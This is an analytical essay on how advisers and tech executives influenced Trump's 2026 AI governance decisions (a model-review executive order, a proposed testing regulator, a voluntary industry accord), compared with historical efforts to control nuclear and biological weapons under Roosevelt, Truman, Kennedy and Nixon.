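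### Evidence from 2,685 White House meetings

To test whether advisers matter, Jost and colleagues collected records of 2,685 meetings between 1947 and 1988 in which presidents from Truman to Reagan discussed foreign policy with their advisers. They split the records into 104,504 remarks by 1,134 people. They also read each record to find the president's decisions and coded whether these moved towards conflict or cooperation.

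Measuring each adviser's hawkishness was difficult because the researchers couldn't rely on what the adviser recommended. Calling someone a hawk because they backed a war would make the argument circular. Instead, the researchers used Cold War surveys of other members of the American foreign-policy elite. With a machine-learning model, they analyzed how answers to 15 questions about force and diplomacy varied with party, education, combat experience and similar facts, then estimated each adviser's hawkishness from their biography.

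An example from a 1954 meeting shows how the measure works. The seven people listed, including President Eisenhower, have an average hawkishness score of 0.52. Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, scores 0.72 and made two of the five remarks shown. Weighting the scores by who spoke raises the average to 0.56, so the discussion was a little more hawkish than the group as a whole.

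Presidents asked for advice in these meetings, and hawks and doves gave them different advice. The more that hawks dominated the discussion, the more likely the president was to choose conflict, even after the researchers accounted for the president's own hawkishness. This is good evidence that advisers don't just repeat what the president thinks.

The finding that advisers affect decisions does not entirely refute Krasner. A president who leans towards war can decide who gets to speak, as Lyndon Johnson did in 1965 when he kept his vice president, Hubert Humphrey, out of meetings on Vietnam after Humphrey opposed escalation. Jost and colleagues considered several such possibilities and still found an effect, but records of meetings cannot show every reason a president had for inviting someone. In *The Role of Advisors* (2025), the same four researchers accept that leaders design their meetings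 partly to limit advisers' influence.

Elizabeth Saunders explains advisers' influence differently in *The Insiders' Game* (2024), which draws on case studies of American wars since 1945. She argues that presidents pay attention to legislators, military leaders and senior officials because these people can cause political trouble. A general who publicly opposes a war, for example, tells voters and journalists that something may be wrong with it. A president might therefore make concessions to an adviser without being persuaded. So a Treasury secretary can influence a president either by persuading him or because the secretary's public dissent would hurt him politically.

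Personal connections may matter less than one would expect. FIU's *Advisory influence in foreign policy decision making* summarizes a talk by Robert Schub, who worked on both studies with Jost. According to the summary, hawks win arguments because others defer to them, and advisers with more experience or better social connections do not have more influence. But this research concerns officials arguing about war, whereas some of the people who swayed Trump on AI in 2026 held no government post and reached him by phone.

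### An order that Trump dropped and then signed

The first episode began in April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. Soon afterward, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting to warn them about the model, according to WTOP News' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). Officials then spent weeks negotiating an executive order under which developers could show their most powerful models to the government up to 90 days before release.

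The draft was mild. Most of it directed agencies to repair their own defences, and one clause expressly ruled out mandatory licensing (Frazier and Rozenshtein 2026, *AI Governance by Phone Call*).

Trump's advisers still disagreed about it. The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn* retells a Politico report, citing unnamed officials, that divides the advisers into three camps. Hegseth and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, wanted stronger controls to keep AI away from China. Sacks wanted weaker ones so that American companies would stay ahead of China. Susie Wiles, then chief of staff, and Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily keep the government informed. Hegseth and Sacks could both call themselves China hawks, so a measure of hawkishness would not have predicted which of them wanted stronger controls.

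Allison's account explains the advisers' positions somewhat better. Bessent worried most about the banks, which his department is responsible for. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Washington Post story that the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies each wanted to be in charge of testing models. Michael's position is harder to explain this way. His job had not changed, but by October *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) placed him with Sacks among those wary of new regulation. Either he changed his mind or the unnamed sources in one of the reports were wrong about him.

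Sacks had left his post as AI czar in March but attended official briefings on the order that week and reportedly said he would not oppose it. On Wednesday 20 May, the White House invited company leaders to watch Trump sign it the next afternoon. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg all spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the guests were already flying in.

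Trump told reporters that he postponed signing the AI executive order because he disliked parts of the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*, 2026). Most other accounts of his reasons come from anonymous sources. Politico reported that Sacks had warned Trump that voluntary review could work like a licensing system in practice and that a later president could easily make it compulsory. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation". Some sources told Nextgov that several chief executives could not attend the ceremony (*White House postpones signing of AI executive order*, 2026). That might have made Trump readier to postpone, but it would not explain why he criticised the text.

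The cancellation surprised and annoyed Wiles and Bessent, according to Wall Street Journal reporting retold in VietTimes' *Hé lộ cuộc đấu đá AI trong Nhà Trắng*. They kept pressing Trump. On 1 June, Bessent, Hegseth and Sacks met at the White House, and Sacks backed a version with a shorter review period, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Signs Downsized AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), citing The New York Times. Trump signed it in private the next day.

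The order shortened the leaked draft's review period from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and gave the commerce secretary a formal role in the process. It was otherwise "nearly identical" to the draft, according to Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026). Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance who now works for a lobbying firm, wrote in BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that Sacks had perhaps won a battle over timing but "lost the war".

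Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) gives Sacks more credit, citing a source who told Axios that he also secured the voluntary framework and the wording against mandatory licensing. But the leaked draft already contained both, so he can't have secured them with his call, though he may have done so in earlier negotiations.

The calls delayed the order by 12 days and took 60 days off the review, and then two advisers, Wiles and Bessent, recovered nearly everything else. Trump changed course twice in under two weeks after hearing from different people, which suggests that advisers make a difference. But the choice was between two voluntary schemes. The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), still opens with a refusal to hold back innovation with burdensome regulation. Wiles herself had publicly rebuked Kevin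 Hassett, the president's economic adviser, for suggesting that the government might license AI models as it licenses drugs. The episode therefore doesn't show whether she and Bessent could have persuaded Trump to sign something compulsory.

### The regulator that Hassabis proposed

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a plan to make testing of AI models permanent. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that supervises American stockbrokers under the oversight of a government agency.

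Under the plan described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, the leading labs would fund the new body, and independent experts would hold most of its board seats. It would test frontier models for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Labs would at first submit models voluntarily for up to 30 days, as in the June order. Once the tests were shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could sell it in the United States. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026).

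Hassabis wanted these rules to cover Chinese models too, but he did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to follow them.

Before publishing, he spent months briefing the administration, European officials and the heads of rival labs. Altman and Nadella praised the plan, and Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions". Some senior White House officials also liked it, and in mid-August they presented a version to Trump and, separately, to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic.

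Trump then phoned Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog*. Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost* recounts that Politico's two unnamed sources disagreed about what Zuckerberg said. One, a senior White House official, said that Zuckerberg opposed the plan. The other said that Zuckerberg did not ask Trump to change position and only wanted the regulator's members to share Trump's light-touch approach. Zuckerberg sounds more accommodating in the second account, but his request would still have put people who disliked regulation in charge of the regulator.

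On 21 August, Sacks proposed an alternative on his podcast, modelled on the film industry's voluntary age ratings, and said that Musk supported it. He argued that the ratings had kept the government from imposing something harsher on Hollywood. In early September the White House was still considering both ideas.

By mid-September, Trump had rejected the proposed regulator. The Wall Street Journal reported on 16 September that Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk had each raised concerns with him directly in the preceding weeks. According to VietTimes, they feared that the new body would concentrate power in a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

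The officials on the other side also had plenty of access to Trump, so better access alone does not seem to explain the three men's influence. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried in Hindustan Times, describes senior officials meeting almost daily for months to plan possible safeguards. They had shown Trump the proposal before he spoke to Zuckerberg.

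Trump placed the call himself, which fits Krasner's account fairly well. Zuckerberg was known to dislike strict oversight. In an essay that August, he argued that delaying a model by even a month would seriously endanger American leadership. Trump may have called a likely opponent of his own staff's plan because he wanted a reason to reject it. He may also have just wanted to hear both sides, and the published accounts of the call do not show which.

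### A 300-word accord

On 24 September, Trump held a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg sat next to the House speaker, Mike Johnson, and the two talked about AI regulation. NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg then suggested to Huang that the main AI companies agree on a set of principles before they next met Trump, and that Zuckerberg circulated a draft and Huang helped win the other companies' support.

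Five days later, Zuckerberg presented the result at a White House lunch. It was about 300 words long, according to 24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*. Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

Gold (2026) first reported the dinner in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, citing one unnamed source. Zuckerberg's part in the final stage is better documented, since Trump called him forward to explain the agreement to reporters.

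Meta, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's xAI signed the Accord. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the lunch but did not sign, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. The signatories promised to set up internal controls, hire independent auditors and have their boards consider the auditors' findings. The Accord gives few details of how this will work. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella*.

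Trump already wanted something like the Accord. He had just refused a regulator and dismissed the calls for a slowdown, but the midterm elections were five weeks away. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data center expansion* (The Standard, 2026) cites a poll taken that month in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. It also quotes Trump comparing the Accord to a constitution and calling it "a form of protection". Without regulating anybody, he could now tell anxious voters that he had acted.

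Hall and Deardorff would call Zuckerberg's help a subsidy to an official who already agreed with him. Zuckerberg did the drafting and Huang did the recruiting. White House staff would have needed weeks to negotiate a text with six competing companies.

The executives had also spent money to get the administration to listen to them. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump. Meta employs Dina Powell McCormick, Trump's first-term deputy national security adviser, who has spent the past year lobbying officials across Washington, according to Hindustan Times' *She Brought Meta and Trump Together*. Some people at Meta now wonder whether courting Trump was wise, since Democrats are about to take over Congress.

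Not everyone with access got what they wanted, however. Amodei was at the same lunch and signed the same page. Two and a half weeks earlier, he had asked for evaluators with company badges and a coordinated slowdown, but he got only a promise of audits.

### The task force

After the lunch, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety and would soon name someone to lead AI policy. In early October he gave that job to Clayton, along with the new Super Intelligence Force.

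This time the group had not yet written its recommendations, so Trump had no text to sign or cancel, but he had already set the limits. Scott Kupor, the federal personnel chief and the group's co-chair, told Curi that under the president's instructions nothing should hold up innovation, and the United States had to stay ahead while finding a safe way forward. Kupor thought AI regulation might be divided among existing agencies. He planned to consult people in energy, manufacturing, security and finance first, while Clayton dealt with the intelligence agencies.

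This arrangement fits Krasner's argument, because Trump chose the advisers and told them which answers were acceptable before they started work. But his instructions leave a good deal open, because almost any testing rule could count as either a safe way forward or a bottleneck, depending on who describes it to him.

Staff changes since then provide a small test of the advisers' influence. Wiles and Cairncross, who favored more oversight according to the Wall Street Journal, both lost their posts after the midterms. If Trump had accepted safeguards only because those two kept asking, his administration should have begun to neglect them. So far, it has moved forward with them instead. On 3 December, the White House said that the Accord's six signatories had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets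 deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January.

This is only weak evidence that the advisers were replaceable, because Bessent remains and the deadlines carry out a promise Trump had already signed. The task force's report, due around the start of February, will be more informative. If it recommends less oversight than the June order provides, losing Wiles and Cairncross may have mattered.

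### Why objections come at the last minute

Frazier and Rozenshtein conclude from the May cancellation that AI policy depends on whoever spoke to Trump last. That describes the morning of 21 May well, but it fits the other episodes less well. Wiles, as chief of staff, could nearly always arrange to speak last, yet her side lost the argument over the regulator. Trump's eventual choices were also more consistent than the rule implies, since each time he chose something voluntary that would not delay American companies for long.

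Timing may matter simply because the president is thinking about other things during the weeks that officials can spend on a draft. Once a ceremony is on his calendar, he has to defend the text to reporters, so he starts paying attention to its flaws.

Objectors also have a reason to wait, since a late objection leaves others less time to answer it. If Sacks had opposed the order in the briefings, Wiles and Bessent would have had days to respond. He went along with it there, then phoned Trump on the morning of the signing, "unbeknownst to anybody", as one official put it, leaving them a few hours.

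Stopping a measure is easier than passing one, and no single opponent has to be very persuasive. Suppose ten people can get the president on the phone, and each has a 10% chance of talking him out of a proposal. If their chances are independent, the proposal survives all ten calls only about 35% of the time. With twenty such people, it survives about 12% of the time.

The May order survived because officials could revise it on their own. They changed 90 days to 30 and brought it back within two weeks. An agreement with China would be much harder to revise, since any change that satisfied Sacks or Musk would also have to satisfy Beijing. Chinese negotiators who had watched Trump cancel his own staff's order on the day of the ceremony might reasonably hesitate to offer a concession before he had signed.

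Supporters of an agreement could reduce this risk by getting likely objectors to commit themselves early and in front of others. That is roughly what happened on 1 June, when Sacks met with Bessent and Hegseth and accepted a text that Trump signed the next day. The concession was a shorter review. Objectors to a cap on computing power might ask for so many concessions that little of the cap remained.

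### Why the voluntary measures got through

| Measure | Who wrote it | What it required of companies | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May draft order | Administration officials | Nothing; they could offer early access for up to 90 days | Trump dropped it |
| June order | The same officials, after Sacks's objections | Nothing; they could offer early access for up to 30 days | Trump signed it |
| Testing body | Hassabis, then White House officials | Nothing at first; later, to pass tests before release | Trump refused it |
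| September Accord | Zuckerberg, with Huang's help | To keep a public promise on controls and audits | Trump signed it |

Whether a proposal is voluntary does not fully explain Trump's decisions. Frazier and Rozenshtein argued in May that voluntary measures were the most this administration would accept, but Trump did not accept all of them. He dropped the May draft, which was voluntary too. The testing body would have started out as voluntary as the June order, with the same 30 days. The prospect of later regulation did not always put him off either, since the Accord includes the possibility that its measures might one day become law.

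The people most likely to object to the two texts that Trump signed had agreed to them first. Sacks backed the June version, and Zuckerberg and Huang produced the Accord. The testing body never had that support, although Musk was polite about it early on. This fits the view that organised interests decide the outcome, although here the interests were a handful of individuals whom Trump likes to consult. OpenAI supported the original May order and Google's AI chief proposed the regulator, so this was not the industry defeating the government.

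These four cases cannot show which condition mattered more. Trump's decision on a compulsory rule that Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk all accepted would show this, but nobody has brought him one.

Trump's administration does use compulsion in other circumstances, but the June restriction on Fable applied to one company during a scare, and the November rule on remote access to chips was aimed at China. A cap on AI development would bind every leading American lab for years, and the heads of those labs can call Trump directly.

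The voluntary measures may also be stricter than they look. Kupor and other officials told Curi that audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law. If an auditor tells a company's board that the company's models are not under control, and the company then assures investors that they are, the investors could sue. How much this matters will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see, which the Accord does not specify.

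## How proposals on nuclear and biological weapons fared with presidents

Historians may have to wait decades to read the notes Trump's aides took after his calls with Zuckerberg and Musk, but the records of earlier presidents are mostly open. Several of those presidents had to decide whether to limit a dangerous technology that a rival also wanted. For four such decisions, made between 1944 and 1969, it is fairly clear which argument reached the president, who delivered it, which groups backed it, how the rival government responded, and whether the decision followed a focusing event (a sudden accident or attack that puts a problem on officials' agenda).

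### Niels Bohr's two meetings

The physicist Niels Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and reached Britain, where officials told him that Britain and the United States were building an atomic bomb. Bohr was sure that their alliance with the Soviet Union would not outlast the war unless something changed, and he expected an arms race. He wanted Roosevelt to tell Stalin about the project before anyone used the bomb, and to begin talks on controlling it while the three countries were still allies.

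In a memorandum of July 1944, quoted in his *Bohr Letter to UN* (1950), Bohr warned that without an agreement "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". As an economic inducement, he added that every nation could share in the industrial uses of atomic energy. But *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that he did not specify how control would operate, such as how anyone would verify it or what would happen to existing weapons.

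Few outsiders have had better access than Niels Bohr. Aaserud's *Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* describes how the British minister in charge of the bomb project and the British ambassador in Washington sympathised with Bohr but would not back him officially. They encouraged him to talk to Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and close adviser to Roosevelt. Frankfurter spoke to Roosevelt and told Bohr that the president was impressed.

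Churchill saw Bohr on 16 May 1944, three weeks before D-Day. A British scientist who helped arrange the meeting had worried about Bohr's "inarticulate whisper". Churchill spent much of the time bickering with his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr had little chance to speak. Roosevelt received Bohr warmly on 26 August and promised to raise the matter with Churchill.

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to reject Niels Bohr's proposal. In a note reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they turned down a suggestion "that the world should be informed" and ordered enquiries into Bohr in case he leaked information to the Russians. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the bomb, recalled in The New York Review of Books that Bohr had never suggested telling the world, but had wanted someone with Roosevelt's authority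 to talk privately to Stalin.

*Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), written three days later by Vannevar Bush, who ran America's wartime science, helps explain what went wrong. It records that the president was very disturbed about security and wanted to know how Frankfurter had heard of the project. Bush himself thought Bohr wanted Britain and America to jointly control the bomb and keep the peace, nearly the opposite of Bohr's proposal.

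Bush largely agreed with Bohr. That month, he and the chemist James Conant advised the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years, that excessive secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union, and that America should share the basic science. If Bohr had worked with Bush instead of going around him, Roosevelt might have heard the same idea from an official he trusted. But the secrecy rules made it hard for people in the project to find out who agreed with them.

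We don't know how Stalin would have responded, because he was never asked. Soviet spies were already sending him information about the bomb, so telling him that it existed would have revealed less than Churchill feared and might have achieved less than Bohr hoped. Roosevelt was warm, but he habitually agreed with visitors and raised his objections later with confidants. Advocates who leave an Oval Office meeting encouraged should probably wait a few weeks before concluding that the president agrees with them.

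### How Acheson's plan became Baruch's

After Hiroshima, presidents did not need to be told that the bomb was dangerous. Scientists from the Manhattan Project organised, lobbied and gave interviews. The public was worried, but its views were inconsistent. In September 1945 about 70% of Americans opposed sharing the secret of the bomb, although 90% thought other countries would soon have it anyway.

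Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, argued for approaching Moscow at a cabinet meeting that month, just before he retired. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that officials about to leave may be good candidates to promote idealistic policies, because they can win a legacy at little personal risk. But they aren't there to follow up. Some of Stimson's colleagues left thinking he wanted to give the Soviets the bomb, and he had no time to correct them.

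In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-in-command, to work out a plan. A panel of consultants under David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, developed the plan, and Oppenheimer drafted much of it. The panel decided that inspections alone would fail. It proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and every dangerous plant, and spread the plants among countries so that no country would gain much if the system collapsed. An inspector who found a national uranium mine would not need to work out its purpose, because the mine itself would be the violation.

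The plan had a technical weakness. Oppenheimer hoped engineers could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in other isotopes so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it. Other scientists soon objected, correctly, that this was impractical.

Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress and conservatives liked, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch said he would not be a "messenger boy" and rewrote the plan.

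| | Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch Plan, June 1946 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining and refining | The international authority owns it | Private industry does most of it, under licence or inspection |
| Response to cheating | Openness gives other countries warning | Swift and certain punishment, possibly by atomic attack |
| Veto in the UN Security Council | Not addressed | No veto on atomic matters |
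| Early steps | Both sides release information gradually | A survey of Soviet resources |
| American bombs | Handed over at the end | Handed over at the end |

Vanity was part of the reason, as Truman later said. But Baruch was also building the coalition a president would have needed. He wrote to senior generals and admirals for their views, according to an editors' note to a letter from Leahy, the president's chief military aide. State Department minutes record him reporting that Senators Connally and Vandenberg, whose committee would handle any treaty, were most emphatic about proceeding by stages. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, had run into trouble with his own atomic diplomacy in late 1945, partly because he left out powerful senators. In Putnam's terms, Baruch moved the plan towards the middle of Washington's win-set and further from Moscow's.

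### Did Washington or Moscow sink it?

Baruch presented his plan on 14 June 1946 as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). Six days later Truman told reporters that he endorsed "all the provisions" (Truman Library transcript, 1946). By then Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had proposed that all countries destroy their atomic weapons within three months. Only the United States had any, and his proposal included no inspections that Washington could accept. In December the UN commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Truman called the result a tribute to the proposal's fairness, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement.

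There is a good case for blaming Washington. Under the plan's sequence of stages, the United States could learn where Soviet uranium and laboratories were, then withdraw and keep its bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's own commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, American ignorance of their research and of their ore, and that the plan required them to give up both at once. Truman refused to "throw away our gun" before he was sure of the other side, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*. By the middle of the year, his administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda.

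Officials in Washington were also overconfident. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years to build their own bomb, but they needed only four. Because of secrecy, people who knew better could not argue with him openly. Secrecy did similar damage to war planning. One plan from January 1946 called for 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven.

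The case against Moscow is at least as strong. From August 1945, Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb. He opposed letting foreign inspectors into the country and did not seem to fear an arms race. When the foreign ministers met in Moscow that December, the Soviets put atomic energy last on a long agenda, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

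Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that either side's position would have been enough to cause it. That seems right, though historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones. Baruch's changes made the plan easier to refuse, but Stalin would probably have refused the gentler version too. An advocate can therefore do almost everything well, get a detailed plan adopted as official policy after a disaster that shocked the world, and still fail because the other government refuses. The modern campaign named after Baruch has not yet had a plan adopted as official policy.

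Besides the political obstacles, inspection posed a problem that no drafting could fix. To be confident that the Soviets had no secret bomb programme, Americans would have needed to go almost anywhere in the Soviet Union. Inspectors with that access could also have found targets for an attack, which Stalin had reason to fear because some Americans wanted one. Several generals and newspaper columnists called for destroying the Soviet programme before it produced a weapon. Even Bertrand Russell, a philosopher with pacifist sympathies, wanted America to threaten war. All of them took the danger of the bomb very seriously, so people who warn officials about a technology cannot assume that frightened officials will choose cooperation.

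### The test ban: Eisenhower changes physicists

The next big proposal, to halt nuclear tests, was narrower and had public support. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. India's prime minister called for a halt to tests. By 1957 American peace groups and thousands of scientists were campaigning against fallout, the radioactive debris that winds carried around the world and that ended up in milk.

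President Eisenhower was interested in a nuclear test ban but heard conflicting advice from eminent physicists. In June 1957 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, brought Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence to see him. They told him that several more years of testing would produce "clean" bombs with very little fallout, and that the Soviets could hide tests from the West.

Eisenhower had few scientists of his own to counter them until October, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite. He responded by making James Killian, the president of MIT, his full-time science adviser, and by moving a committee of scientists into the White House. In the spring of 1958 they told him that a ban could be monitored reasonably well and would benefit the United States, which was ahead in weapon design. Nuclear physics had not changed much in ten months, so the advice was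 probably different because it came from different physicists. The ban's supporters got their chance because of Sputnik, an event that had nothing to do with fallout and that none of them would have chosen.

### Seven inspections or three

Other countries can detect a nuclear test in the air by collecting the debris. A test deep underground produces only a tremor, which can look like a small earthquake, so somebody may have to visit the site to tell which it was.

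In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides met in Geneva and agreed that a network of 160 to 170 land stations, with some ships, could detect all but fairly small explosions. American scientists then analysed new underground tests and found them harder to tell apart from earthquakes than the Geneva experts had believed. A physicist at RAND, a research institute close to the US Air Force, also calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity. In theory, a 300-kiloton blast might look like a one-kiloton blast, though digging the cavity would be an enormous job. The idea helped opponents of the ban, but the physics was sound, and later experiments confirmed that muffling works to some extent.

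The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 while they negotiated a test ban. No treaty required the pause, which lasted until September 1961, when the Soviets resumed with a very large series of tests. By early 1963 the United States had reduced its demand from 20 on-site inspections a year to seven, and the Soviets offered three. Khrushchev thought American negotiators had told him three would do, and he felt cheated. Many senators thought seven was too few.

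During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union were close to nuclear war for nearly two weeks, and their leaders could not easily talk. One of Khrushchev's most important letters took about 12 hours to reach Kennedy. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he had the message read out on Moscow radio because that was faster than sending it through diplomats.

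The Cuban missile crisis led to the hotline, a direct teleprinter link that the US and Soviet governments agreed to set up in June 1963 and opened at the end of August. It is the nearest precedent for the incident channel. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, had promoted the idea well before the crisis. The hotline cost very little and required no change to either arsenal, and after October 1962 its purpose was obvious.

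The crisis did much less to resolve the inspection dispute. Kennedy and Khrushchev seemed keener on an agreement afterwards, as McGuire would expect, but four months later their negotiators still disagreed over whether to allow seven inspections or three.

### Leaving the hard part out

Kennedy and Khrushchev avoided the dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the ban. In a speech on 10 June 1963, Kennedy announced talks in Moscow and promised that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. On 2 July, Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water. Each side could detect those tests with its own equipment, so neither had to let inspectors in. The negotiators finished in ten days.

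The Senate still had to consent, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were unenthusiastic. They asked for four safeguards:

- a vigorous programme of underground tests
- well-funded weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere
- better equipment for detecting foreign tests

Kennedy promised all four. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, told senators that the United States was ahead and that the treaty would help it stay ahead. Teller testified against the treaty. The Senate approved it in September by 80 votes to 19.

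The test ban treaty became popular because of fears about fallout in children's milk, but a security argument helped it pass the Senate. Its supporters had to concede a lot. The treaty cut fallout dramatically, but the United States conducted more nuclear tests after signing it than before. Supporters of a cap on AI development might face a similar bargain, in which the military and the labs accept a limit on something visible in return for a promise that the important work can continue elsewhere.

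Khrushchev signed the treaty even though he had far fewer weapons than Kennedy. This is weak evidence against McGuire's premise that a country which expects to catch up will refuse limits that leave it second. It is weak because the Soviets could keep trying to catch up through underground testing. The deal between the two leading powers also did not bind China, which denounced it and tested its first bomb in October 1964.

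### Nixon gives up germ weapons

In November 1969 Richard Nixon announced that the United States would renounce biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. It was the first time a major power had unilaterally given up a whole category of weapons it had developed.

Accidents with chemical weapons drew attention to biological weapons too, because Congress and the press tended to treat the two as one topic. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army testing ground in Utah after a trial of nerve gas. Richard McCarthy, a Democratic congressman, began asking what chemical and biological weapons the Army had and what they were for. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, asked for a review, and Nixon ordered one in May 1969. In July newspapers reported a chemical weapons leak at an American base on Okinawa.

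Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, had been working on biological weapons policy since a summer at the government's arms control agency in 1963. On a visit to the Army's biological laboratory, he heard that germ weapons were attractive because they were much cheaper than nuclear ones. He thought this was a reason for the United States not to want them, because a country that already had nuclear weapons would gain little from a cheaper weapon, while its poorer enemies would gain a great deal.

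In 1967 Meselson helped organise a petition to President Johnson from some 5,000 scientists, which had no obvious effect. Two years later Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, was running Nixon's National Security Council and managing the review. Meselson sent him papers and could put his case to him directly. It is hard to tell how much this access mattered, because Johnson was fighting in Vietnam with tear gas and herbicides and had not asked for a review, while Nixon had a defence secretary who wanted one.

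The review gave Nixon mainly military reasons for giving up biological weapons. Germs take days to make people ill, their effects depend on the weather, and the United States could deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. However, Army trials over the Pacific had suggested that biological weapons could work over very large areas. Meselson made the better argument, that these weapons added little to American power but could add a lot to other countries'.

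The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep an offensive biological weapons option, but Nixon sided with Defense Secretary Laird, the State Department and his science advisers, who opposed it. He still let the military keep the tear gas and herbicides it was using, and he retained chemical weapons for retaliation.

Nixon decided quickly to give up biological weapons, after a six-month review, because he asked Moscow for nothing in return. MacCarthy and Schonander's plan for AI talks would also avoid bargaining.

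In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons but has no inspections. It then secretly built the largest germ weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Meselson himself found their story plausible during the 1980s, but after the Soviet Union collapsed he led the investigation that disproved it. Nixon's decision was still reasonable, because he had judged that America was better off without the weapons whatever Moscow did. But as coordination it failed for two decades, during which Washington could not prove that Moscow was violating the convention.

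### What the successful proposals had in common

| | Bohr, 1944 | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Test ban, 1963 | Germ weapons, 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main argument | An American lead will be temporary, the danger permanent | Only international control can prevent atomic war | Tests poison everyone; America is ahead | Little use to America, great use to poorer enemies |
| Who carried it | Frankfurter, then Bohr | Acheson's committee, then Baruch | Science advisers under two presidents | Meselson, Kissinger, Laird |
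| Coalition | A few sympathetic officials | Scientists, the State Department and wary senators | Scientists and peace groups, then the military | Civilian officials and scientists |
| Focusing event | None | Hiroshima | Fallout, Sputnik, Cuba | Accidents with nerve gas |
| Rival's response | Nobody asked | Refusal | Agreement, without inspectors | A treaty signature, then cheating |

The proposal that followed Hiroshima failed, even though the bombing was a much bigger shock than the sheep deaths that preceded Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. A focusing event seems to help most when a cheap, fully developed proposal is already available, as with the Moscow-Washington hotline. Access to the president doesn't explain the outcomes either, since Bohr failed despite meeting Roosevelt in person, while Meselson succeeded working through Kissinger.

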